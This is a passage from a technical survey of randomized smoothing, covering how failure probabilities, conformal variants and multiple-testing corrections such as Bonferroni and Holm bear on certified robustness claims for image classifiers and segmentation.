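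The paper's own method, BinCP, checks whether the label's score on each noisy copy passes a fixed cut-off. The share of copies that pass is an estimated probability, like the vote share in CERTIFY, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's when nearly all copies pass. If all 256 copies pass, the lower bound at β = 0.001 is 0.973 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.884 with Hoeffding's inequality.

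BinCP does bound every calibration score at once. It sets aside a total error η, divides it equally among the calibration examples and the possible labels of the test input, and raises the nominal coverage by η to compensate. With η = 0.01, 200 calibration examples and 10 classes, each bound may fail with probability about 0.00005. Such a small probability is practical because the calibration sets usually have only 100 to 250 examples and the Clopper–Pearson bound widens slowly as the permitted error shrinks. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies per input were enough to produce small prediction sets.

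Zargarbashi and colleagues remove the correction. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration example and once to the test input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction at a higher nominal coverage. It estimates no average, so there is no estimation error to correct. They apply the smoothing theorem to the coverage itself. If the set contains the true label of a clean input with probability q over the noise, it still contains that label when the input is moved by r with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). This bound is convex in q, so it also holds after averaging over inputs. To guarantee 90 per cent coverage at r = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, RCP1 needs a nominal coverage of 96.3 per cent on clean inputs.

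On ImageNet, its sets are about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate that processing 5,000 images with a large model takes under 3 minutes with RCP1, compared with almost 6 hours for BinCP with 128 copies. The price is that the sets vary more from one noise draw to the next, and that the guarantee has a weaker form:

for every x̃ within r of x: Pr over data and noise [ y ∈ C(x̃) ] ≥ 1 − γ

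The words "for every" are now outside the brackets. The attacker may know the model and the threshold but must choose the perturbation without knowing the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* extends the idea from sets of labels to certificates. It replaces the expensive certificate with a cheap test, the proxy, whose strictness it tunes on unlabelled calibration data. The guarantee limits the rate of false approvals:

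for every x̃ within r of x: Pr over data and noise [ the proxy approves x̃, and f(x̃) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ 0.05

With this limit, the proxy approved 56 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, while standard smoothing certified 70 per cent. The proxy's certification step needed one run of the network, compared with 1,950 for standard smoothing. The 5 per cent is a share of all inputs, so up to about 9 per cent of the approved ones could be wrong, and all of these could belong to a single class. CERTIFY's α limits the chance of a false certificate for each input separately, so that chance cannot exceed α for inputs of any class.

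A weaker variant of robust conformal prediction makes the perturbation random as well. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* describes a 2023 method by Ghosh and colleagues in which perturbations come from a distribution and the prediction sets have to cover only a proportion of them. As with probabilistic robustness, an attacker can then choose a perturbation from the rest.

### Random weights

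Some models are random even without smoothing. A Bayesian neural network, for example, has a distribution over its weights and can draw new ones for every prediction. This randomness need not change the meaning of α for a smoothed classifier. If each noisy copy of the input gets its own independent draw of the weights, p_A is the probability of the top class over both weights and noise, g is still deterministic, and CERTIFY's guarantee holds as before.

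The situation changes when the output itself has to stay random. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, give the example of predicting whether an oncoming car will turn left or wait. Averaging over noisy copies could produce a path between the two that no driver would take. Their method groups the outputs into clusters, averages within each cluster after trimming outliers, and returns one of these averages at random, with larger clusters more likely. It also draws a box around most of the outputs in each cluster. The guarantee is

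for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r: Pr over weights and noise [ the output at x + δ lies in a box ] ≥ P

where P is computed from estimated probabilities, so the whole statement holds only with confidence 1 − β over the samples used for the estimates. As in CERTIFY, one batch fixes the clusters and boxes, and a fresh batch provides the counts. Each cluster needs three Clopper–Pearson bounds, so with M clusters each bound gets β/(3M) of the permitted error.

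Here β corresponds to α in CERTIFY, which has no counterpart to P. If P is 0.95, up to 5 per cent of outputs can fall outside the boxes even when every estimate was correct. An attacker who submits the same perturbed input again gets a new draw and another chance of a bad output. The guarantee also assumes that the clusters stay the same for all inputs near x, so it does not cover a system that forms new clusters for each input.

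Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone flying around obstacles. In one simulation of 100 flights, 36 crashed with the original controller and 10 with the smoothed one. These crash rates are measured rather than guaranteed, because P applies to the controller's output at a single time step, not to a whole flight.

### Votes from only some of the copies

A system may also discard some noisy copies before it counts votes, for example those on which the model has low confidence. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine copies out of ten and gives one class 90 per cent of the remaining votes. The 0.9 is a probability among retained copies. Over all the noise, the probability that a copy is retained and f returns that class on it is only 0.09.

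Putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, which can be too large because the share of retained copies changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample on a line with σ = 1. The classifier f labels copies below −1 as 0 and copies above 1 as 1, and the filter discards the rest. At x = −0.1, label 0 has 57.6 per cent of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the filtered classifier changes its answer at x = 0, which is 0.1 away. More samples would not help, because the error is in the formula, not the estimate.

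Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and counts votes as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones. In the counterexample this gives a radius of exactly 0.1. In the case where the class has 90 per cent of the retained votes and its rivals share the rest, the class has probability 0.09 and its rivals at most 0.01, so the general formula gives a radius of 0.49σ. With sampling, their algorithm again has a failure probability for each input, taken over the noise drawn. They also show that the usual formula remains valid for the filtered votes if the retained region is convex.

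### Two guarantees of 99.9 per cent

Suppose two companies test their classifiers on the same colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. One guarantees that 99.9 per cent of perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 0.5 leave its classifier's answer unchanged. The other runs CERTIFY with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5 and obtains a certified radius of 0.5.

A random perturbation from the ball has a length close to 0.5, but that length is spread over 150,528 dimensions, so its component in any one direction is typically about 0.0013. Suppose the first company's classifier has a flat decision boundary at distance 0.004 from the image. A random perturbation crosses it about once in 1,000 times, so the guarantee is correct. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary crosses it every time, with a perturbation 125 times smaller than the stated radius. The same can be true of every image the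 company tests.

CERTIFY would not give this classifier a radius of 0.5. To do so, it would need a lower bound of 0.8413 on the top-class probability. The true probability is 0.503, and the chance of so large an overestimate is practically zero. α permits a different kind of failure. If the second company's classifier has a flat boundary at distance 0.499, CERTIFY issues a certificate of at least 0.5 in about 1 run in 4,000. An attacker can break that certificate, but only with a perturbation of at least 0.499.

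## How many certificates in a test set may be wrong

Researchers usually run CERTIFY on hundreds or thousands of test images and report the share that it certifies. The failure probability α limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately, so the number of false certificates can grow with the size of the test set.

### The expected number, and the chance of at least one

Suppose CERTIFY processes m images. Each one yields a false certificate with probability at most α, and expected values add, so

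expected number of false certificates ≤ α · m

At α = 0.001, this allows an average of up to 0.5 false certificates in 500 images and 10 in 10,000. The limit holds even if the images share their noise, because expected values add whether or not the errors are independent.

The chance of at least one false certificate does depend on independence. If CERTIFY draws fresh noise for each image, all m images escape a false certificate with probability at least (1 − α)^m, so

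chance of at least one false certificate ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^m

| Images m | Expected number, at most | Chance of at least one, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A researcher who certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001 therefore cannot infer from α alone that every certificate is correct. The table also doesn't show that at least one is probably false, because its figures are for the worst case, in which every image has the maximum chance of a false certificate.

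### Why the real number should be lower

With 100,000 samples, an image whose top-class probability, p_A, is above 0.99993 cannot receive a false certificate. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) plots the distribution of p_A for several smoothed classifiers, and in every case most images fall in a narrow interval just below 1.

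A run over 10,000 images can still easily include a few overestimates. Where p_A is between 0.5 and 0.99, these typically make the claimed radius too large by only a few thousandths of σ. Such an error changes the number of images reported as robust at radius 0.5 only if the true radius is just below 0.5 and the claimed radius is just above it.

Results from Cohen and colleagues show how rare this is. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, they certified 42 per cent of the 10,000 test images as correct at radius 0.5 and 25 per cent at radius 0.75, so about 1,700 images have radii in between. If these radii are evenly spread and f is the worst case for every image, about 24 images lie within one standard error below the threshold at radius 0.625. Even for these, the chance of false certification is mostly far below 0.001. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of images falsely counted as robust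 at that radius is about 0.007, compared with the general limit of 10.

### Approximate certified accuracy

The certified accuracy of g at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly and for which no perturbation shorter than r changes the answer. Nobody can compute this for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues report the approximate certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. They treat the approximate certified accuracy at r = 0 as the ordinary accuracy of g.

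The approximation is too high if CERTIFY falsely certifies images, and too low if CERTIFY abstains on robust images or gives them too small a radius. The underestimate is usually larger. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate limit of z/√n on the accuracy lost to finite sampling, averaged over all thresholds for p_A between 0.5 and 1. Here n is the number of samples, and z is a normal quantile that depends on α and is a little above 3 at α = 0.001. The limit is about 1 percentage point with 100,000 samples, 3 with 10,000 and 10 with 1,000.

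Missed certificates only make a classifier look worse than it is. To claim that g has at least a certain accuracy, a researcher has to rule out wrong certificates, which make it look better than it is.

### Theorem 6

Cohen and colleagues give a lower bound on the true certified accuracy in Theorem 6. For a fixed radius r, call an image good if g classifies it correctly and robustly at r, and bad otherwise. Let Y be the number of images that CERTIFY counts as correct and robust at r. The user also chooses ρ, the permitted chance that the lower bound itself is wrong. The proof has four steps.

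1. Y is the number of good images counted plus the number of bad images counted. Each bad image is counted with probability at most α, so its contribution to Y has a mean of at most α and a variance of at most α(1 − α).
2. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded variables is likely to exceed its mean. If there are b bad images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ, CERTIFY counts at most αb + √(2bα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3 of them.
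3. There are at least as many good images as CERTIFY counts, so subtracting this limit from Y gives a lower bound on the number of good images.
4. The number b is unknown. In the first term, the proof replaces b with m minus the number of good images and solves for the latter. Under the square root, it replaces b with m, which is at least as large.

Dividing by m gives

certified accuracy ≥ [ Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ] / (1 − α)

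At α = ρ = 0.001, the formula subtracts the following amounts, in percentage points:

| Term | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Square root | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| ln(1/ρ)/(3m) | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.09 | 0.24 |

If CERTIFY gives a certified accuracy of 49 per cent (245 of 500 images), the formula guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that the true certified accuracy is at least 47.96 per cent. Most of this 1.04-point correction allows for more false certificates than expected, since their expected share is at most 0.1 per cent.

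### Counting directly

Bernstein's inequality is convenient but loose for small numbers. The last term in the table doesn't contain α, so the formula would subtract 0.46 points for 500 images even if false certificates were impossible.

The binomial distribution gives a more direct answer. If the noise is independent across images, the probability of getting at least a given number of false certificates in 500 images is no higher than the probability of getting at least that many heads in 500 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.001. The probability of four or more heads is 0.0017, and of five or more, 0.0002. So with 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 4 certificates are false, or 0.8 per cent of the images. For 10,000 images the limit is 21, or 0.21 per cent.

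This count still treats all 500 images as possible sources of error, although CERTIFY can falsely count only bad images. If CERTIFY counts 245 images and 4 of these are bad, then at most 259 images are bad, namely those 4 and the 255 it did not count. The chance that CERTIFY counts 4 or more of 259 bad images is at most about 0.00015, and lower if there are fewer bad images, so the data rule out 4 errors at the 99.9 per cent level but do not rule out 3.

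The refinement matters most when CERTIFY certifies every input. *Double Down on Defense* reports this for perceptual hashes at a radius of 0.2, with 300 pairs of images for each of eight hashes and α = 0.001. By the general formula, the chance of at least one false certificate among 300 pairs is at most 26 per cent before the noise is drawn. But if even one pair were not robust at radius 0.2, CERTIFY would have certified all 300 with probability at most 0.001. For any one hash, the result therefore supports the claim that all 300 pairs are robust at that radius, with 99.9 per cent confidence. A 26 per cent risk would require hundreds of borderline pairs, and CERTIFY would have failed to certify nearly all of them.

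### The ImageNet check

Cohen and colleagues applied Theorem 6 to 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and α = ρ = 0.001. They plotted the approximate certified accuracy and the lower bound against the radius, and the two lines almost overlapped. They called the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adapts the theorem to classifiers that return k labels and also calls the difference negligible when α is small.

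A correction of about one percentage point is small next to an accuracy of 49 per cent, but at large radii it can exceed the reported accuracy. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies as low as 0.01 per cent, or one image in 10,000. At α = 0.001, Theorem 6 gives a negative lower bound for that accuracy, so it cannot exclude a true certified accuracy of zero.

Cohen and colleagues note that the lower bound holds pointwise, meaning at one radius at a time. The plot does not show this limit. The bound has at most a 0.001 chance of being wrong at radius 0.5, but the chance of an error somewhere along the curve could be higher. Someone who looks at the curve first and then picks the most impressive radius cannot claim 99.9 per cent confidence for that point.

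The direct count avoids this problem. If CERTIFY wrongly counts an image as robust at radius r, the image's certificate is also false at its own claimed radius, which is at least r. So at every r, the number of wrongly counted images is at most the number of certificates that are false at their own radius. For 500 images, that number is at most 4 with 99.9 per cent confidence, so lowering the whole curve by 0.8 points gives a bound that holds at all radii at once. This bound covers one classifier at one noise level, and a comparison of several noise levels has to allow for the extra curves.

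### The choice of test images

Everything so far concerns the certified accuracy on the images tested. Readers usually want to know how the classifier would do on other images from the same source, and estimating that from the tested images adds an error that α does not cover.

The 49 per cent that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet at radius 0.5 comes from 500 images, which can represent at most half of the 1,000 classes. They took every hundredth image in the validation set. If we treat these as a random sample, the standard error is

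√(0.49 × 0.51 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 44.6 to 53.4 per cent. For a fair comparison with Theorem 6, the sampling error needs the same one-sided confidence of 99.9 per cent, which corresponds to 3.09 standard errors. That is 6.9 points, more than six times the correction for false certificates. With 10,000 images, the figures are 1.5 and 0.24 points, so the choice of images remains the larger source of error.

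One calculation can cover both errors. Let a be the true certified accuracy over the whole source of images, and let q be the probability that CERTIFY counts a randomly drawn image. A good image is counted with probability at most 1 and a bad one with probability at most α, so q ≤ a + α(1 − a), which rearranges to

a ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α)

If CERTIFY counts 245 of 500 images, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on q is about 42.1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. The formula subtracts 0.06 percentage points from this to give the bound on a. The adjustment is much smaller than in Theorem 6 because the interval for q already accounts for randomness in both the noise and the sample.

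Certifying more images would narrow this interval, but a smaller α or more noisy copies of each image would barely change it. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time has to choose between more images and more copies per image. Seferis and colleagues found that cutting the number of copies by a factor of 10 to 100 commonly reduces the certified radius by about 20 per cent at the same confidence. The researcher could use the time saved to certify a much larger test set.

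### A change in the data

The calculation for q assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images. Suppose half of the test images are easy and half are hard, with certified accuracies of 80 and 18 per cent, for an average of 49 per cent. If 70 per cent of the images the system later receives are hard, the average falls to 36.6 per cent. This loss of 12.4 points is larger than either of the other errors, and more sampling from the original source would not reveal it.

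No general formula limits this error, so it can be the largest or the smallest of the three. Using a standard benchmark doesn't rule it out. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of rules for when to accept a classifier's answer, takes calibration images from the CIFAR-10 training pool and evaluation images from the official test set. It warns that accuracy can shift even between test sets nominally from the same distribution, and that its experiments cannot verify the assumption that the calibration and evaluation images share a distribution.

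CERTIFY's guarantee holds for each input separately, so it remains valid when the data change. But CERTIFY may then certify far fewer images, or certify wrong labels.

Methods that replace sampling with calibration are more exposed to changes in the data and to many failures at once. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the top-class probability without sampling at test time, then subtracts a fixed margin determined once on a calibration set. The bound fails with probability at most β + γ, where β covers the noise and γ covers the network's errors. This probability is also over the calibration images and the test image, so if the data change, the failure rate can exceed this limit. If the data don't change, the expected number of failures among m test images is at most (β + γ)m. But the failures are not independent, because all the images share one margin. The formula 1 − (1 − α)^m therefore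 does not apply, and an unlucky calibration set can produce many failures at once.

### What papers report in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use very different numbers of samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses 100,000 on one small device and 10,000 on another. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Khilji and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 to estimate its probability. The corresponding numbers are 100 and 5,000 in *Double Down on Defense*, and 50 and 1,950 for the smoothing baseline in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) computes its Clopper–Pearson bounds from 200 samples.

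The limit αm is the same for all of these sample sizes. Fewer samples widen the band of borderline inputs, so the actual number of false certificates may come closer to the limit. Fewer samples also lower the largest radius that can be certified. In *Double Down on Defense*, seven of the eight hashes have a mean certified radius of 0.2993, which is the maximum for 5,000 samples at σ = 0.10 and α = 0.001. With more samples, the certified radii might have been larger.

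When these papers split the permitted error, they mostly split it within a single input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of statements that must all hold, but those statements concern the classes of one image. Khilji and colleagues split the error for an image between the bound for its top class and the bounds for the rival classes. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) splits it among the estimated quantities used in one certificate. These splits ensure that each certificate fails with at most the stated probability, but they don't reduce the expected number of false certificates below αm.

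*Double Down on Defense* describes its confidence statement as "pointwise for each certified pair". *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* does correct across inputs in one variant of its method. With n calibration images and a total permitted error of δ, it allows each image's bound to fail with probability δ/n. This correction covers the calibration of the low-compute test but gives no joint guarantee for the certificates of future images.

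Some papers still use small test sets. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* evaluates age estimation on 100 face images, a sample size at which an accuracy near 50 per cent would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. The paper uses the same images for every method, which makes comparisons between methods more precise but does not make the images more representative.

Some papers also compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, the share of inputs that withstood attack exceeded the certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper calls the comparison a consistency check and attributes the gap to a conservative bound. A weak attack would produce the same gap, so the comparison cannot show how many certificates are false.

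Readers can usually apply the direct count themselves if a paper gives α and the number of test images. Khilji and colleagues also publish the record for each of their 10,000 images. But every calculation in this section assumes that each certificate fails with probability at most α, and a mistake in the method can make that assumption false. Khilji and colleagues found such a mistake in AuditVotes, a published smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the classifier has low confidence. Its code bounds a class's share of the retained copies, but the proof needs a bound on the class's share of all copies. If the code puts the wrong probability into the formula for the radius, α no longer limits how many certificates are false.

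## Corrections when many statements must hold together

A few false certificates among 10,000 barely change a classifier's certified accuracy, but some conclusions fail if even one certificate is false. An attacker who can choose which of 10,000 images to attack needs only one whose certified radius is too large. Similarly, if a researcher certifies 10,000 images and then presents the one with the largest radius, the per-input guarantee doesn't cover that image, because the guarantee requires an input fixed before the noise is drawn and the researcher chose the image after seeing the votes. If all 10,000 certificates are correct, the chosen one is correct too, however the researcher chose it.

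When many statements must hold together, the user has to limit the family-wise error, the chance that at least one of them is false. The standard method is to give each statement a smaller failure probability.

### The union bound

Suppose that certificate i out of m is false with probability at most αᵢ, and let F be the number of false certificates. Then

Pr[ F ≥ 1 ] ≤ E[F] ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ

The first inequality holds because F is a whole number and is at least 1 whenever any certificate is false, so its expected value is at least the probability of that event. The second holds because expected values add. Neither step assumes independence, so the certificates may share noise, images or models.

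The bound is exact if no two certificates can fail on the same draw. It is loosest if all m certificates always fail together, because the family-wise error is then α instead of mα.

Sampling the noise independently for each certificate barely loosens the correction. To keep the family-wise error at 0.001 over 10,000 certificates, the union bound allows each one a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. With independent noise, the exact limit is 1 − 0.999^(1/10,000), or 1.0005 × 10⁻⁷.

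### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction uses the union bound and divides α equally among the m inputs. The user runs CERTIFY on each input with α/m in place of α, and the radii it returns are then all correct with probability at least 1 − α.

A user who only needs to know which inputs are robust at one radius r, fixed in advance, can do slightly better. An input qualifies if its top-class probability exceeds τ = Φ(r/σ). For an input with k votes out of n, the p-value is the chance of k or more votes if the true probability were exactly τ, so a small p-value is evidence that the input qualifies. Bonferroni certifies every input whose p-value is at most α/m. Holm's 1979 procedure works as follows.

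1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, until the last is compared with α.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Certify every input before it, and abstain on it and all later ones.

With five inputs and α = 0.001, the two procedures can differ:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Bonferroni | Holm limit | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
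| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | certify | 0.0002 | certify |
| 0.00015 | 0.0002 | certify | 0.00025 | certify |
| 0.0003 | 0.0002 | abstain | 0.00033 | certify |
| 0.0004 | 0.0002 | abstain | 0.0005 | certify |
| 0.003 | 0.0002 | abstain | 0.001 | abstain |

Holm's limits keep the family-wise error at or below α, although they look too generous. Suppose that b of the m inputs do not qualify, and consider the first of these that Holm certifies. Every input before it in the list qualifies, so at most m − b inputs come before it, and its limit is at most α/b. A false certificate can therefore occur only if at least one of the b unqualified inputs has a p-value of α/b or less. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most b · α/b = α.

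Holm's correction certifies every input that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. But it requires the same radius for all inputs, so it does not directly replace Bonferroni's when CERTIFY gives each input its own radius.

### The cost in radius

When all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which leaves a gap below 1 of about

ln(1/α) / n

Dividing α by m adds only ln m to the numerator. For α = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the numerator rises from 6.9 to 16.1, so the gap grows by a factor of only 2.33. The radius changes proportionally less, because Φ⁻¹ near 1 changes slowly with the logarithm of the gap. With 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, or to 3.53σ for a million inputs.

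The correction costs more when there are few samples:

| Samples, all in agreement | Radius at α = 0.001 | Radius at α = 10⁻⁷ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.04σ | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.14σ | 13% |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.95σ | 8% |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.60σ | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4.16σ | 4% |

When the votes are divided, the lower bound is about z standard errors below the vote share, where z is 3.09 at α = 0.001 and 5.20 at 10⁻⁷. For an input with 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the correction lowers the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. For an input with 51,000 votes, the radius falls by about two-thirds, from 0.013σ to 0.004σ. An input with 50,600 votes loses its certificate, because the smallest count that gives a certificate rises from about 50,490 to about 50,820.

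Restoring the original radii takes about 2.3 times as many samples when the votes all agree and about 2.8 times as many when they are divided. For a test set of 10,000 images, this would make an already long computation two to three times longer, whereas accepting slightly smaller radii requires no extra computation.

### Bounds for several classes

A single certificate may also depend on several estimates. For example, the tighter of two certificates in Schuchardt and Günnemann's *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) compares the top class with its runner-up, so the lower bound L and the upper bound U must both hold.

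The T-CERTIFY procedure in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) divides α between these two bounds, giving α′ to L and the rest to U. It tries ten values of α′, from 0.1α to α, and keeps the one that gives the largest radius. When α′ = α, it sets U to 1 − L, as CERTIFY does.

The proof covers a split chosen in advance, but T-CERTIFY chooses the split after seeing the votes. The failure probability is then at most 1.9α, well below the 10α that a union bound over the ten splits would allow, because the errors at different splits overlap. L is highest at α′ = α, so if it is too high at any split, it is also too high there, which happens with probability at most α. Similarly, if U is too low at any split, it is also too low where its share of α is largest, which happens with probability at most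 0.9α. A user who runs the whole search at α/1.9 keeps the stated guarantee and loses very little radius.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* divides α by the number of classes, so that the intervals for all classes hold together. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each interval may fail with probability 10⁻⁶. To reduce this cost, the paper proposes a class partitioning method:

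1. Draw a first batch of noisy copies. Put the leading class and the runner-up in groups of their own, and all other classes in one common group.
2. While the common group has more votes than the runner-up, move its largest class into a group of its own.
3. Draw a new batch, compute a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound for each other group, and divide α by the number of groups.

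An upper bound for the common group is also an upper bound for every class in it. On ImageNet, the partitioning method usually needs only three to five groups. In the paper's experiments, dividing α by the number of classes worked better than CERTIFY's shortcut at high noise, where the votes spread over many classes, and worse at low noise. The partitioning method performed nearly as well as whichever of the two was better.

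Giving α/2 to each of two bounds, as Voráček does, is enough for the radius if the first batch fixes the guessed class, as in CERTIFY. The paper also argues that this split is an error, and it offers a counterexample based on a multinomial distribution. At α/2 per interval, the probability that the intervals for all classes hold together can fall below 1 − α, but the radius does not need all of them. Let L be the lower bound for the guessed class and U the largest of the upper bounds for the other classes. We don't know which of the other classes has the highest true probability, but it does not depend on the second batch. U can be below that probability only if this class's own upper bound is too low, which happens with probability at most α/2. L is too high with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either bound fails is at most α, however many classes there are.

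Dividing α by 1,000 is therefore valid but unnecessary when the guess comes from a separate batch of samples. With 10,000 samples that all agree, this division gives a radius of 2.99σ, compared with 3.15σ for four groups, 3.17σ for two bounds at α/2 each, and 3.20σ for CERTIFY.

### One test for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) certifies such label maps on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. Each image requires about 2.1 million tests, one for each pixel. The tests share their noise because every noisy copy of the image supplies one vote for each pixel. The union bound still applies because it does not require the tests to be independent.

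Fischer and colleagues first consider two direct approaches. One treats the whole label map as a single class, so changing even one pixel produces a different class, and hardly any map gets a majority. The other runs CERTIFY at α/N on each of the N pixels and takes the smallest radius. A single pixel on the border between two objects, where the base classifier's output keeps changing, can then leave the whole image without a certificate.

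SegCertify sets one threshold τ for all pixels and can abstain on individual pixels. Like CERTIFY, it guesses the class from one batch of noise samples and counts how often that class appears in another. It uses each pixel's count to compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the guessed class has a probability of at most τ. It then uses Holm's procedure to choose which pixels to label. With probability at least 1 − α over the noise, every label it gives matches the ideal smoothed model's label and stays the same under any perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(τ). At τ = 0.75, this radius is 0.67σ.

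With 100 copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, a pixel tested alone would need 89 votes. The Bonferroni limit for 2.1 million pixels is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which requires 98 votes. Holm's method starts from the same limit, but it also accepts pixels with 97 votes if at least about 77 per cent of all pixels have 98 or more votes. It accepts pixels with 96 votes if at least about 97 per cent of all pixels have 97 or more votes.

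This helps explain why the choice of procedure made little difference in the experiments. With images at quarter scale and σ = 0.25, SegCertify labelled 84 per cent of pixels correctly and abstained on 7 per cent, while the base model labelled 87 per cent correctly. Replacing Holm with Bonferroni increased abstentions by at most about 0.3 percentage points in all but one of the Cityscapes settings. In that setting, which used a model that combines several image scales, abstentions rose by 1.7 points. Fischer and colleagues still recommend Holm because the correction takes only about 0.1 seconds of the more than a minute needed for each image.

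The effect of the correction itself is easier to see in how accuracy changes with τ. With 300 copies, accuracy fell slowly until τ reached 0.92 and then collapsed, because even pixels with unanimous votes could no longer pass. The formula gives nearly the same threshold, since a unanimous pixel's p-value of τ³⁰⁰ stays below the limit for 2.1 million tests only up to τ = 0.931, a radius of 1.48σ. For a single test, τ could be as high as 0.977, a radius of 2.00σ.

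Fischer and colleagues also tested the methods on synthetic data with 100 components, each belonging to one of two classes. The simulated base model errs with probability γ on 99 components and 5γ on the last. They used 100 copies in each batch, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, and increased γ from 0 to 0.1. The single-class approach failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. The approach that runs CERTIFY on each component worked until it could no longer show a majority for the last component, and then it lost every certificate at once, while SegCertify degraded gradually.

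They attribute most of SegCertify's abstentions to wrong guesses from the first batch. The binomial distribution suggests a different cause. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will almost never lose a vote among 100 copies, so the guesses for the 99 ordinary components should be correct. But a test at level α/100 requires 93 votes out of 100, and this is hard to reach:

| Error rate γ | Chance of passing one test alone (89 votes) | Chance of passing with Bonferroni (93 votes) |
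|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 21% |

The abstentions therefore come mainly from the second batch, which is too small for the stricter test. With 1,000 copies in each batch, SegCertify certified nearly every component, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Attacks on many outputs at once

An attacker who wants to change the predicted labels of several pixels must use one perturbed image to change them all. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* to prove that more outputs remain unchanged than separate certificates can show.

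Suppose two outputs depend on different halves of an image, and changing either one requires a perturbation of at least 0.8 in its own half. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 can change either output alone. Changing both requires a perturbation of √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13, so at least one output stays unchanged, although two separate certificates would guarantee neither at this budget.

Many models rely mainly on nearby pixels, though most do not divide the image so neatly. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore use a different noise distribution for each part of the output, with less noise in the relevant region and more elsewhere. The resulting certificates show how sensitive each output is to changes in each region. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, then finds the minimum number of outputs that must survive any permitted attack.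 If the noise is the same in every direction, as in SegCertify, each output has a certified radius that does not depend on where the perturbation falls. The attacker then gains nothing by dividing the perturbation between regions, so counting the outputs separately gives the same answer as the program.

A collective certificate of this kind also needs all its individual bounds to hold at the same time. If sampling error had raised one of the two bounds to 0.8 from a true value of 0.5, a perturbation of size √(0.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.94 could change both outputs. That is within the attacker's limit, so the claim that at least one output survives would be false. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this risk by dividing α among all the estimates that enter the program.

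### One set of models for a whole test set

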